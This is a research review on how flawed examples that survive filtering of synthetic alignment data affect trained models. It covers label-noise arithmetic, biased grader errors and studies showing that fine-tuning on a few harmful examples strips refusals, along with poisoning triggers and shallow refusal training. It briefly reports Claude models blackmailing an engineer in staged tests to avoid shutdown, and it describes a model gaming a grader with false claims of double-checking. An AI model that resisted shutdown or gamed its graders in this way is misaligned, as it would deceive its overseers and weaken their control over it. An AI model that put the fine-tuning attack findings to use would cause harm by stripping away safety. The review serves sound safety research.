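# How clean synthetic alignment data must be: the effect of flawed examples left after filtering

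## Synthetic alignment data and the flaws that survive filtering

Synthetic alignment data is training text that one language model writes to teach another the values and behaviour its developers intend. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any text, including one in which an AI lies or helps a burglar. Teaching it to behave as a trustworthy assistant takes further examples, which a capable model can write far more cheaply than people can.

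Model-written text contains mistakes, so developers filter it, usually with another language model as the judge, but some flawed examples get through. A flawed example is a training example that is wrong, harmful or subtly contrary to the intended behaviour; all others are clean. The flawed examples left after filtering are the dataset's residual flaws. How good the filter must be depends on how much damage these flaws do.

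Synthetic alignment data includes conversations, each with a user's request and a model's answer, and documents, such as articles and stories, that describe or depict AI systems behaving well. Developers usually generate both from a written statement of values. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In the usual method, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes it, developers break such a text into separate values or facts, generate many varied documents that each reinforce a few of them, and then remove duplicates and low-quality items.

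### One example from prompt to training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes one full, randomly chosen transcript from its "difficult advice" dataset. In each transcript, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The researchers built the dataset because earlier Claude models, in staged tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

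The process begins with a prompt that gives Claude the constitution and a summary of the worrying behaviour, that a model is "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". Claude derives a list of principles from this, then invents several types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type. In the scenario from the published transcript, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid in the Pacific Northwest writes that ransomware attacks now move faster than the analysts can follow. The rules require a human to approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, because an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019. The architect asks whether the threshold for automated action should go up to 20% or 25%.

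Claude first drafts an answer only to test the prompt. It reads the two together and rewrites the prompt to sound more like a real person. It then answers again with the relevant part of the constitution in its instructions, though the finished transcript omits that part. Finally, a fresh copy of Claude rewrites the answer with the same part of the constitution in view. In the final version, Claude declines to name a number. It tells the architect that a decision this important belongs to operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators, asks what went wrong in 2019, and points out that a faster approval process might help without giving the automation new powers.

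Models trained on data without the last rewrite misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for models trained on data with it.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted this pipeline and used the model Claude Opus 5 to score each transcript from 0 to 10, separately for agreement with the constitution and for realism. A transcript needed at least 9 for agreement and 8 for realism, minimums that Lowet and Kurzeja set after reading a pilot sample by hand. Further rules removed any text that mentioned Claude or Anthropic, left a blank to fill in or linked to an invented page. The 4,000 advice scenarios yielded 1,960 transcripts, and the 18,000 story drafts yielded 16,321 stories. Much of the loss in the advice set came from the generator refusing to draft a prompt, the ban on naming AI products and limits on stock phrases, so it does not show that half of the advice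 was bad.

The examples that pass the filter are used for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model receives the architect's message and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Wherever its prediction differs from the token in the transcript, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the transcript's token more likely. Training doesn't check whether the answer is right, so it would have pushed the model just as hard towards a reply that told the architect to disable the approval rule and keep quiet about it, if the filter had let one through.

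### Why some flaws remain

Errors are common before filtering. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) generated 4,413 examples of how an AI agent should authorise the helper agents it delegates work to. A judge found at least one error in 1,542 of them (35%), and the remaining 2,871 became training data. If the judge missed one in ten flawed examples, about 170 of those 2,871 would still be flawed, or more than 5%.

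Judges miss errors, and they also disagree with people. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model add short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, to 51.4 million pretraining documents, so that the assistant's values would be present from the start of training. They tuned a judge against human reviews of 83 reflections, over about 50 versions of its prompt, until its accept-or-reject verdicts matched the reviewers' about 80% of the time. They used the judge to choose the model that would write the reflections and to improve that model's prompt, then generated the full set. On a test pool of 5,000 documents, the judge accepted 95.4% of the chosen model's reflections. If 4.6% of the full set would also have failed, about 2.4 million substandard reflections went into training. That estimate is rough, since the test pool had its own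 mix of documents and many rejections concerned form, such as a missing reference to an article of the constitution.

A judge can also share the weaknesses of the model whose work it checks. Kutasov and colleagues filtered one dataset with the model that scores answers in their ordinary training, and got worse results than with a judge given specific instructions. They attributed this to the scoring model, which, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in the situations the dataset covered.

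### Five kinds of flaw

Residual flaws fall into five kinds, according to what a model could learn from them. The examples here are invented.

- Random mislabelling: a judge compares two answers to a question about tax deadlines and, by a slip, marks the worse one as better.
- Compliance with a harmful request: an answer to someone who wants to break into a neighbour's house opens with a refusal and then explains how to do it.
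- Confidently wrong advice: an answer tells a patient, without a word of doubt, to make up for a missed dose of blood thinner with a double dose the next day.
- Subtly off values: an answer to the grid architect recommends keeping the approval rule but treats the people who enforce it as an obstacle to manage.
- Flaws that always occur with the same cue: whenever the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the assistant) opens with a certain label, the answer gives in to the user, and without the label the answers are sound.

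These kinds of flaw can overlap, and it is often impossible to tell from a single example which kind it is. One answer that gives in to a user looks like an isolated mistake, and a reviewer would have to look across the dataset to see that all such answers share a label.

Mislabelling matters most in preference pairs, where a label says which of two answers to a prompt is better. Wrong labels turn up even in carefully prepared data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that checks AI systems' answers for harm. Its developers examined 3,107 apparent mistakes by an intermediate version and traced 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. The filter's genuine mistakes included misjudging answers that first refuse and then comply, and answers with subtle harm on everyday subjects such as privacy and property crime. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening sentence will pass the first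 kind.

A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, may start to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, summarize the research on it as models going from specific bad behaviours to a consistently misaligned persona.

Subtly wrong values are the hardest flaw to filter, because every sentence can look acceptable on its own. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained models on synthetic records of AI agents at work, some of which included harmful actions such as ending another agent's process. The results suggest that removing these actions is not enough, and that the generating model's dispositions can survive a filter that checks the text's meaning and later appear as a different kind of misbehaviour. Standard safety benchmarks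 did not distinguish the affected models from the others. This is a single study, and its records included hostile interactions by design, so ordinary alignment data may have less of this problem.

A trigger is a cue that switches on a learned behaviour. Attackers can plant triggers, but triggers can also arise by accident. Lowet and Kurzeja found that 33.6% of the system prompts in their constitutional data opened with the label "Deployment context:" because of a phrase in their own template. They reduced it and similar phrases to under 1% of records. The label was harmless by itself, and they report no bad answers clustered behind it. If there had been such a cluster, the model could have learned to behave badly whenever it saw the label.

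### Count, share and dose

The amount of flawed data has two measures. The count is the number of flawed examples, and the share is their percentage of the dataset. Developers tend to think about filters in shares, because a judge's error rate is itself a percentage. But a fixed share means ever more flawed examples as a dataset grows:

| Dataset | Size | Flawed examples at a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
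| Advice transcripts, Lowet and Kurzeja | 1,960 | about 20 |
| Stories, Lowet and Kurzeja | 16,321 | about 163 |
| Fine-tuning conversations, Minder and colleagues | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Annotated documents, Minder and colleagues | 51.4 million | 514,000 |

The 1% is an illustrative assumption; none of these teams measured its residual flaws this way. Three hundred flawed examples would make up 15% of the advice transcripts but only 0.1% of the 300,000 conversations. We can't tell from the share alone whether those 300 would do the same damage in both datasets.

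Even a few thousand examples can affect a model's values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The advantage vanished after 5,000 unrelated training examples. Still, if 3,000 documents can shift a model's values in a direction its developers want, a similar number might shift them in a direction they don't.

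A dose-response curve shows how a measured behaviour changes as the count or share of flawed examples in the training data rises. Researchers produce one by training several models on different doses and plotting the results. The same method works for good data. Kutasov and colleagues found that the rate of blackmail kept falling as they enlarged their set of constitution documents, up to 350 million tokens. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety conversations from 0% to 60% of the fine-tuning set, and found that the first 5% brought most of the gain in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). But they kept the total at 300,000, so count and share rose together and their effects can't be separated.

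The shape of such a curve determines how strict a filter needs to be. If harm rises in a straight line, removing half of the flaws removes half of the harm. If the curve stays flat and then jumps, the filter only has to keep the share of flawed examples below the jump. If harm climbs steeply at the lowest doses and then levels off, as the benefit of the safety conversations did, cutting the share from 20% to 10% achieves almost nothing.

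### The puzzle

Models tolerate a large share of random labelling errors in their training data, but a few hundred documents with the same bad content can implant a behaviour.

Both statements can hold because the effect depends on the kind of flaw. Random errors push the model in many directions and largely cancel out, while consistent errors push it the same way. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports an experiment that relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The classifier's false alarms fell by half, but the share of harmful answers it caught also fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had begun to treat the whole topic as safe. The experiment involved a classifier rather than an assistant, but the side effect is more telling because the new labels were meant as corrections.

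The same share of synthetic documents can also have very different effects depending on their content. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic stories and articles about AI. When the AIs in these documents behaved well, the models' rate of choosing a misaligned action fell from 45% to 9%. When the AIs behaved badly, the rate rose only to 51%, and it did not rise at all on questions from sources the documents did not cover. Some errors may matter even less. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) suggests that developers can tolerate some faulty steps in synthetic reasoning examples if a later training stage rewards correct final answers, though the evidence comes from one small model and one set of school-level maths problems.

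Most researchers who study these effects plant the flaws deliberately, and planted flaws are usually more uniform than accidental ones. Their results therefore tend to overstate the harm from flaws left in a filtered dataset, but by how much depends on where the accidental flaws come from. Errors by many careless human labellers might well vary, but a single model that writes a whole dataset repeats its habits. For example, a third of Lowet and Kurzeja's system prompts began with the same label. If the same model also scores the examples, it may pass the same mistake every time.

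## Why random labelling errors mostly average out

Researchers call it label noise when a judge accidentally marks the worse of two answers as better. These errors are random and don't all point the same way, so the more numerous correct labels on similar pairs outweigh them. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out how much the model loses.

### The arithmetic of random errors

Let y stand for the correct label of a pair: +1 if the first answer is better, −1 if the second is. A judge that reverses each label independently with probability e reports y in a share 1 − e of cases and −y in the rest. The average report is therefore

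(1 − e) × y + e × (−y) = (1 − 2e) × y

As long as the error rate e is below one half, this average keeps the correct sign, and its size is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At 50% the labels are random, and above 50% a model trained on them learns the opposite of the truth.

Random labelling errors weaken the signal but leave the chance variation between individual labels as large as before, so more data is needed. In an invented example, people choose answers that admit uncertainty in 55% of pairs. With 10,000 correct labels, chance typically moves the observed percentage by about half a point, so the five-point lead over an even split is ten times the chance variation. If the judge reverses 20% of the labels, the observed percentage falls to 53% (80% of 55 plus 20% of 45), and the lead is six times the chance variation. This is the same ratio as 3,600 correct labels would give, with a typical chance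 error of 0.83 points. If the judge reverses 40%, the lead falls to one point, or twice the chance variation, the same ratio as 400 correct labels would give.

In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)²:

| Labels reversed | Signal left | Correct labels that 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 400 |
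| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The rule is most accurate for questions on which correct labels would split almost evenly. If 95% of the correct labels favoured one answer, 10,000 labels with 20% reversed would estimate that percentage only about as precisely as 970 correct ones. This loss of precision matters less than it might seem, because with such a large majority very few labels are enough to show which answer is ahead.

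Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, introduced the standard model of random labelling errors, in which each example starts with a correct label that noise may then corrupt, independently of the other examples. They gave an upper bound on the number of examples that suffice for learning, and showed that the learner can estimate the noise rate knowing only that it is below one half. A later paper, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, gives the number of examples as roughly d/(εΔ²), where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is, ε is the error the learner will accept and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the highest rate that still permits learning. The number therefore grows with the inverse square of Δ, as in the table. These results concern how much information the examples contain, and don't guarantee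 that a particular training method will find the best rule. Angluin and Laird also showed that searching for that rule is intractable in general.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed the two kinds of error to have different rates, as when a judge wrongly rejects good items more often than it wrongly accepts bad ones. They showed how to correct the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that on average it equals the loss on clean labels. When both rates equal e, the correction takes (1 − e) times the loss for the given label, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label and divides by 1 − 2e. The method reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted. Noisy labels still require more data, because dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies chance variation along with the signal.

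### What random errors cost in preference training

Preference optimisation trains a model by making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. The most common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model. Since each pair carries one binary label, the theory applies almost directly. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what DPO learns from unlimited data with random errors. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model trained on correct labels learns to prefer A with probability 90%. With 20% of the labels reversed it learns 74%, and with 40% reversed it learns 58%. A stays ahead in both cases, but its distance from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels reversed.

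Real training sets are finite, so the effect of labelling errors has to be measured in experiments. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran the first systematic test, with models that are small by current standards. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, in four pairs. The researchers used a reward model (a model trained to score answers) with 11 billion parameters to label the better answer in each pair, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, trained the small model on the result with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers above the starting model's. They tested two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, and repeated each run five to ten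 times.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, and did worse than the starting model only at 50%, when the labels contained no information.

The inverse-square rule may explain why the curve bends so late. The summarisation task had about 93,000 training prompts with four pairs each, or about 372,000 pairs. By the rule, these are equivalent to about 60,000 correct pairs at 30% noise, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. Sixty thousand pairs are probably plenty for a model of that size, but 3,700 may not be. The estimate is rough because four pairs from the same prompt are not fully independent.

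Noise rates this high occur in practice. Gao and colleagues collected published rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 15% to about 41% for AI judges. Some of that is honest disagreement about which answer is better, so "noise" isn't quite the right word for it. Labels from a weaker model can even improve a stronger one.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used a larger model (2.8 billion parameters) and real human labels from a public set of about 170,000 dialogues. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of training pairs, then tested how often the model ranked the human-preferred answer first, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 63.63% with no swaps, and 62.27%, 61.28%, 58.54% and 55.23% with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs swapped. It fell by about 2.4 points over the first twenty points of noise and by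 about 6 over the next twenty.

Wu and colleagues point out that their starting point of 0% was not clean, because the original labels already contained errors. When two sources of error are independent, their factors multiply. If 25% of the original labels were wrong and a researcher then reversed 20% of all labels at random, the remaining signal would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, as if 35% of the labels were wrong. Experiments on human labels therefore begin partway down the curve, unlike those of Gao and colleagues, where the reward model defined what counted as correct.

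In recent experiments on more capable models, 20% noise did more harm than "average out" might suggest. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with SimPO, a relative of DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the model won 17.1% of comparisons before this training and 32.1% after it. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, it won 25.1%, losing almost half of the gain. Liang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the task. For Mistral-7B, reversing 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 90.6% to 86.2% after training on general dialogue and from 63.0% to 56.8% on summarisation. Reversing 40% lowered the rates to 82.7% and 49.6% respectively. They suggest that summarisation suffers more because its quality is more objective.

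### When the model learns the errors one by one

Random errors average out only if the model learns what many pairs have in common. A large model can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and DPO encourages this late in training. In DPO, a label affects the model more strongly the more it disagrees with the model's current preference. Once the model gives the better answer a probability of 90%, a correct label has a strength of 0.1 and a reversed one has a strength of 0.9. If one label in ten is wrong, the effects of the nine correct labels and the one reversed label cancel exactly, and the model has nothing more to learn from what the pairs have in common. After that, it can reduce its loss further only by memorising particular pairs.

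Liang and colleagues found that, with 20% of the summarisation labels reversed, Mistral-7B's win rate fell as expected, from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three. A developer who suspects random errors would do better to collect more pairs than to train longer on the same ones.

Finding the wrong labels is harder. Gao and colleagues tried a filter that kept only pairs whose reward model scores clearly differed. It helped when the simulated judge erred mostly on close pairs, despite discarding more than half of the data. It didn't help with fully random errors, because these occur in clear pairs as often as in close ones. Keeping the model closer to its starting point didn't help either, and sometimes made results worse.

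One can also look for pairs with high loss under the partly trained model, but in theory this is difficult too. Liang and colleagues calculated that if people prefer the better answer only 60% of the time and 30% of the labels are wrong, a DPO-trained model must be within four percentage points of its final preferences before a correct pair reliably has a lower loss than a reversed one. They designed a loss that separates the two more easily, and discarded the worst-scoring 20% of pairs between passes. With this method, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 68.8% to 77.8% over three passes on the same noisy summaries.

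Cho and colleagues kept every pair but gave less weight to the fragile ones, which they identified by changing the model slightly in the direction that most weakens its preferences and measuring how much each pair's margin fell. In a dataset with 20% of its labels reversed, the fifth of pairs with the lowest weight contained 30.1% reversed labels, and the fifth with the highest contained 16.9%. The difference is real, but most of the pairs with the lowest weight were still labelled correctly.

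Another approach is to estimate how reliable each labeller is. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats the correctness of every label as unknown and alternately updates the model's preferences and a reliability score for each labeller. Suppose a labeller with a reliability of 80% prefers an answer that the model gives only a 10% chance of being better. The label then has about a 31% chance of being right, so training pushes mostly against it. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points. The proof that the scores converge to the labellers' true reliability assumes that the model's preferences are already correct, which is a strong assumption because the model learns those preferences from the same labels.

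### Errors that favour one kind of answer

This averaging depends on the errors not favouring one kind of answer. Suppose that longer answers are better in 55% of pairs, and that 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the longer answer still wins in 54% of the data (90% of 55 plus 10% of 45). If they all come from a judge that sometimes marks down an answer for being long, they all fall on pairs where the longer answer should have won, and its share drops to 45%. The model then learns that shorter answers are better. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes this worse, because it reduces the chance variation but not the bias.

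Cho and colleagues ran this comparison with the same type of model and the same dialogues as Wu and colleagues. They reversed labels either at random or so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary DPO in percent.

| Labels reversed | At random, Wu and colleagues | At random, Cho and colleagues | By length, Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
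| 10% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 51.7 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.0 | 52.0 |

Random errors in ten percent of the labels lowered accuracy by one point. The same number of length-dependent errors lowered it by almost twelve, leaving the model barely better than guessing. The last column doesn't fall steadily, and the two random columns differ by up to 1.8 points, so small gaps in the table mean little. A ten-point gap is large enough to matter.

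The method that Wu and colleagues designed to resist noise did even worse. With 40% of the labels reversed by length, it scored 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. The method gives less weight to pairs that contradict the model's current preferences. When the errors follow a consistent pattern, the model probably learns that pattern first, and the method then gives less weight to the correct labels that could have fixed it. Estimating the reliability of labellers is similarly difficult if a single model labelled the whole dataset, because there is no other labeller to compare it with.

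This seems to conflict with a finding of Gao and colleagues, who compared three types of noise and concluded that the rate matters and the type doesn't. One simulated judge erred at random, another erred more often on close pairs, and the third added a random error to each answer's score. None was biased towards a style of answer, so their conclusion is about types of undirected error. The third judge was meant to imitate a reward model that has learned human preferences imperfectly, but a real reward model's mistakes need not be independent from one answer to the next. It may, for example, consistently overrate long answers.

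Errors can also fail to cancel when they come in blocks. Suppose a generator builds 10,000 preference pairs from 100 templates, and a judge labels all the pairs from a given template either correctly or incorrectly. At a 20% error rate, 20 templates are mislabelled. The dataset contains only 100 independent judgements, which by the inverse-square rule are worth about 36 correct ones. If the 20 mislabelled templates have nothing in common, their effects still partly cancel across the dataset, but the model will learn the wrong lesson on the subjects they cover.

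Synthetic data is prone to both problems, since the same model often writes and judges the whole dataset. A judge's rate of agreement with human reviewers doesn't reveal either one, because a judge that agrees with them 80% of the time could be making random errors, which would average out with more data, or it could be wrong about the same 20% of cases on every run. An attacker who controls some of the labels would choose consistent errors, which is why researchers who study deliberate corruption find effects from far smaller amounts of bad data.

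### Unreliable graders in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another language model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader passes a share a of the good answers and a share b of the bad ones, a model that writes good answers with probability p earns an average score of b + (a − b) × p, so the signal it can learn from is a − b. A grader that passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones leaves a signal of 0.6, the same as preference labels with 20% random errors.

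Learning stops when a grader passes good and bad answers at the same rate (a = b), which can happen even when its error rate looks low. If 90% of a model's answers are already good, a grader that passes everything is right 90% of the time, but the model learns nothing from it. A grader may also pass good answers considerably more often than bad ones on average but do the reverse on some subjects, where training would make the model worse. A grader's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, and developers need the two pass rates separately, preferably by subject.

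Consistent errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in a fixed dataset. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, all of which claim to have double-checked the work. In a set of preference pairs, these answers would stay as rare as they were at collection, but in reinforcement learning the model gets a high score whenever it writes such a claim, so it writes more of them and the grader's error rate climbs as training continues. The error rate measured before training therefore doesn't limit how high it can rise.

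There is much less direct evidence for reinforcement learning than for preference pairs. Gao and colleagues expected their curve to hold there too, because the methods optimise essentially the same objective, but they didn't test it. They describe an earlier robotics benchmark for reinforcement learning, B-Pref, in which one of the simulated judges looks only at the last part of each performance. They left that judge out of their study because people don't usually evaluate a text by its ending. Model graders have similar blind spots, though. The filter in *HaloGuard 2.0* misjudged some answers that first refuse and then comply.

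### Flawed transcripts have no label to reverse

The factor 1 − 2e doesn't apply directly to conversations and documents, which make up most synthetic alignment data. A reversed preference label pushes exactly against the correct ones, so the two can cancel, whereas a flawed transcript only makes its own words more likely. If 5% of the answers about a certain kind of dilemma are bad, a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would answer such dilemmas badly about 5% of the time, however large the dataset was.

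Part of the argument carries over to alignment data. If one flawed answer is too harsh, another too vague and a third mistaken about a fact, each makes a different failure slightly more likely, and the good answers remain the most likely by a wide margin. The model learns what many examples have in common, and these flaws have little in common. If all of the flawed answers flatter the user, the model can learn flattery as a single alternative to the good answers.

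Later training on clean data can also repair some of the damage from poor text. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on film reviews written by an untuned model, then gave it preference training on clean pairs. It scored clearly lower than a model that had started from good reviews until preference training had moved both models far from their starting points. In a second experiment, they mixed rejected answers into the fine-tuning data. The more rejected answers they added, the less closely the model had to be held to its starting point for the best result. A developer who wants to keep most of what the first stage taught could therefore repair less of the damage this way.

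## How a few harmful examples weaken a model's refusals

Unlike random labelling errors, answers that comply with harmful requests all push the model in the same direction, and they weaken refusals, which earlier training instilled only shallowly. Training on ten such answers alone can remove most of a model's refusals. After filtering, the few harmful answers that remain are mixed with thousands of ordinary examples, and the damage they do varies widely between models.

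### Why refusals are easy to lose

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests mostly by changing how it begins its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two openly released models, Llama-2 and Gemma, and 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned that a refusal in ordinary text usually continues as a refusal, so safety training needs to teach little more than the opening words. The safety-trained version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and on harmful text its predictions differed from the base model's mainly in the first few tokens.

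Resistance is much weaker after the opening of an answer. When the first five tokens were already harmful, the safety-trained Llama-2 went on to answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases. The training examples are probably the cause. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) points out that they nearly always put the refusal at the start, so the model isn't trained to stop halfway. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because a model that always refuses at once never gets a low score for what it would have written after a harmful start.

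Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes its largest corrections at these opening tokens, because a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to its weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

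The researchers tested this explanation by penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 answered 4.6% of the test requests harmfully, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* that protecting a few opening tokens is not enough, because fine-tuning can also change later tokens.

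Training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which many of the answers began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. The rate of harmful answers after a five-token harmful start fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The model also lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. Results from older models may therefore overstate how fragile refusals are in models trained with such methods.

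### Harmful examples on their own

The best-known measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, with five passes over each set. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 330 other harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5, the most harmful.

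| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3 | 50.0 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples took just five updates. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost almost all of its refusals at the smallest number of examples tested, so the experiment can't show how few it takes to begin weakening them.

These datasets contained only harmful answers. They show what an attacker with access to fine-tuning can do, and how few examples can undo a model's refusals when no good examples counteract them. Every example also came with a system prompt telling the model always to carry out instructions, and the test used the same prompt. Flawed examples left in alignment data after filtering are mixed with good ones and don't come with such a prompt.

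### Harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones

Yang and colleagues tested data much closer to what remains after filtering. They used five small open models and five ordinary datasets for tasks such as summarising chats or turning questions into database queries. The datasets ranged from 5,082 to 77,577 training examples. To each, they added 0, 100, 500 or 1,500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then trained for a single pass over the data. They then counted how many of 700 other harmful questions the model answered harmfully.

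They also tested five moderation tools as filters. GPT-4o performed best, catching 1,108 of the 1,500 harmful questions (74%). They then trained on the 392 it missed. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for the largest dataset, the database queries.

| Model | No harmful examples | 100 (0.13%) | 500 (0.64%) | 1,500 (1.9%) | The 392 left by the filter (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
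| Gemma 2B | 4.5 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 45.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.1 | 48.7 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 53.1 | 59.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.0 | 2.7 | 57.1 | 57.7 | 27.9 |

Gemma, Mistral and Qwen lost much of their resistance after the first 100 harmful examples, about one in 800, and further examples had little added effect. The two Llama-2 models barely changed at 100 but lost resistance sharply somewhere between 100 and 500. A filter that left 100 harmful examples would therefore have been good enough for the Llama-2 models but nearly useless for the other three.

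The jump in Llama-2's harmful answers also depended on the other training data. With 500 harmful examples mixed into command-line tasks, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 56.3% of the questions harmfully, compared with 6.6% when the examples were mixed into chat summaries. With 1,500 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers passed 50% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset.

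More ordinary data did not protect the models. One hundred harmful examples did less damage to Gemma (34.6%) and Qwen (43.0%) in the smallest dataset than in the largest, even though they made up 1.9% of the smallest, about fifteen times their share of the largest. Training on the largest dataset also involved many more updates, which may explain part of the difference. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, likewise found that the number of harmful examples mattered more than their share of the data when the harmful answers were tied to a trigger.

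The 392 examples that GPT-4o missed did less harm than 500 random ones in 24 of the 25 combinations. For Gemma and Qwen, they usually did less harm than 100 random ones. The filter probably caught the most blatant examples and left milder ones, each of which did less damage than a typical planted one. Even so, the missed examples left Gemma, Mistral and Qwen answering between 26% and 51% of harmful questions, depending on the dataset. The Llama-2 models answered 4% to 28%.

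*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested much higher shares of harmful data, mixing harmful examples into a dataset of film-review sentences and fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it. The harmful score was 72.7 with 5% harmful data, 78.9 with 10%, 74.9 with 20% and 82.0 with 50%. Nearly all of the damage had occurred by 5%, so cutting the share from 50% to 5% would have lowered the score by less than ten points. Yang and colleagues measured only 46.4% for Llama-2-7B with about 9% harmful data. The two teams trained and tested their models differently, so a threshold from one set-up doesn't transfer to another.

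Somewhat newer models are also vulnerable. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 0.2% of one set of harmful requests and 1.3% of another before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a dataset that included harmful examples raised these rates to 26.0% and 42.2%, while fine-tuning on harmless data resulted in rates of 0.2% and 3.5%. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports that both Qwen and Llama models gave many more harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning on half-harmful data. A training method that explicitly limits harm kept harmful answers close to their original level. All these models are far smaller than the ones leading companies deploy, which may respond differently.

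### Harmless data lowers refusals too

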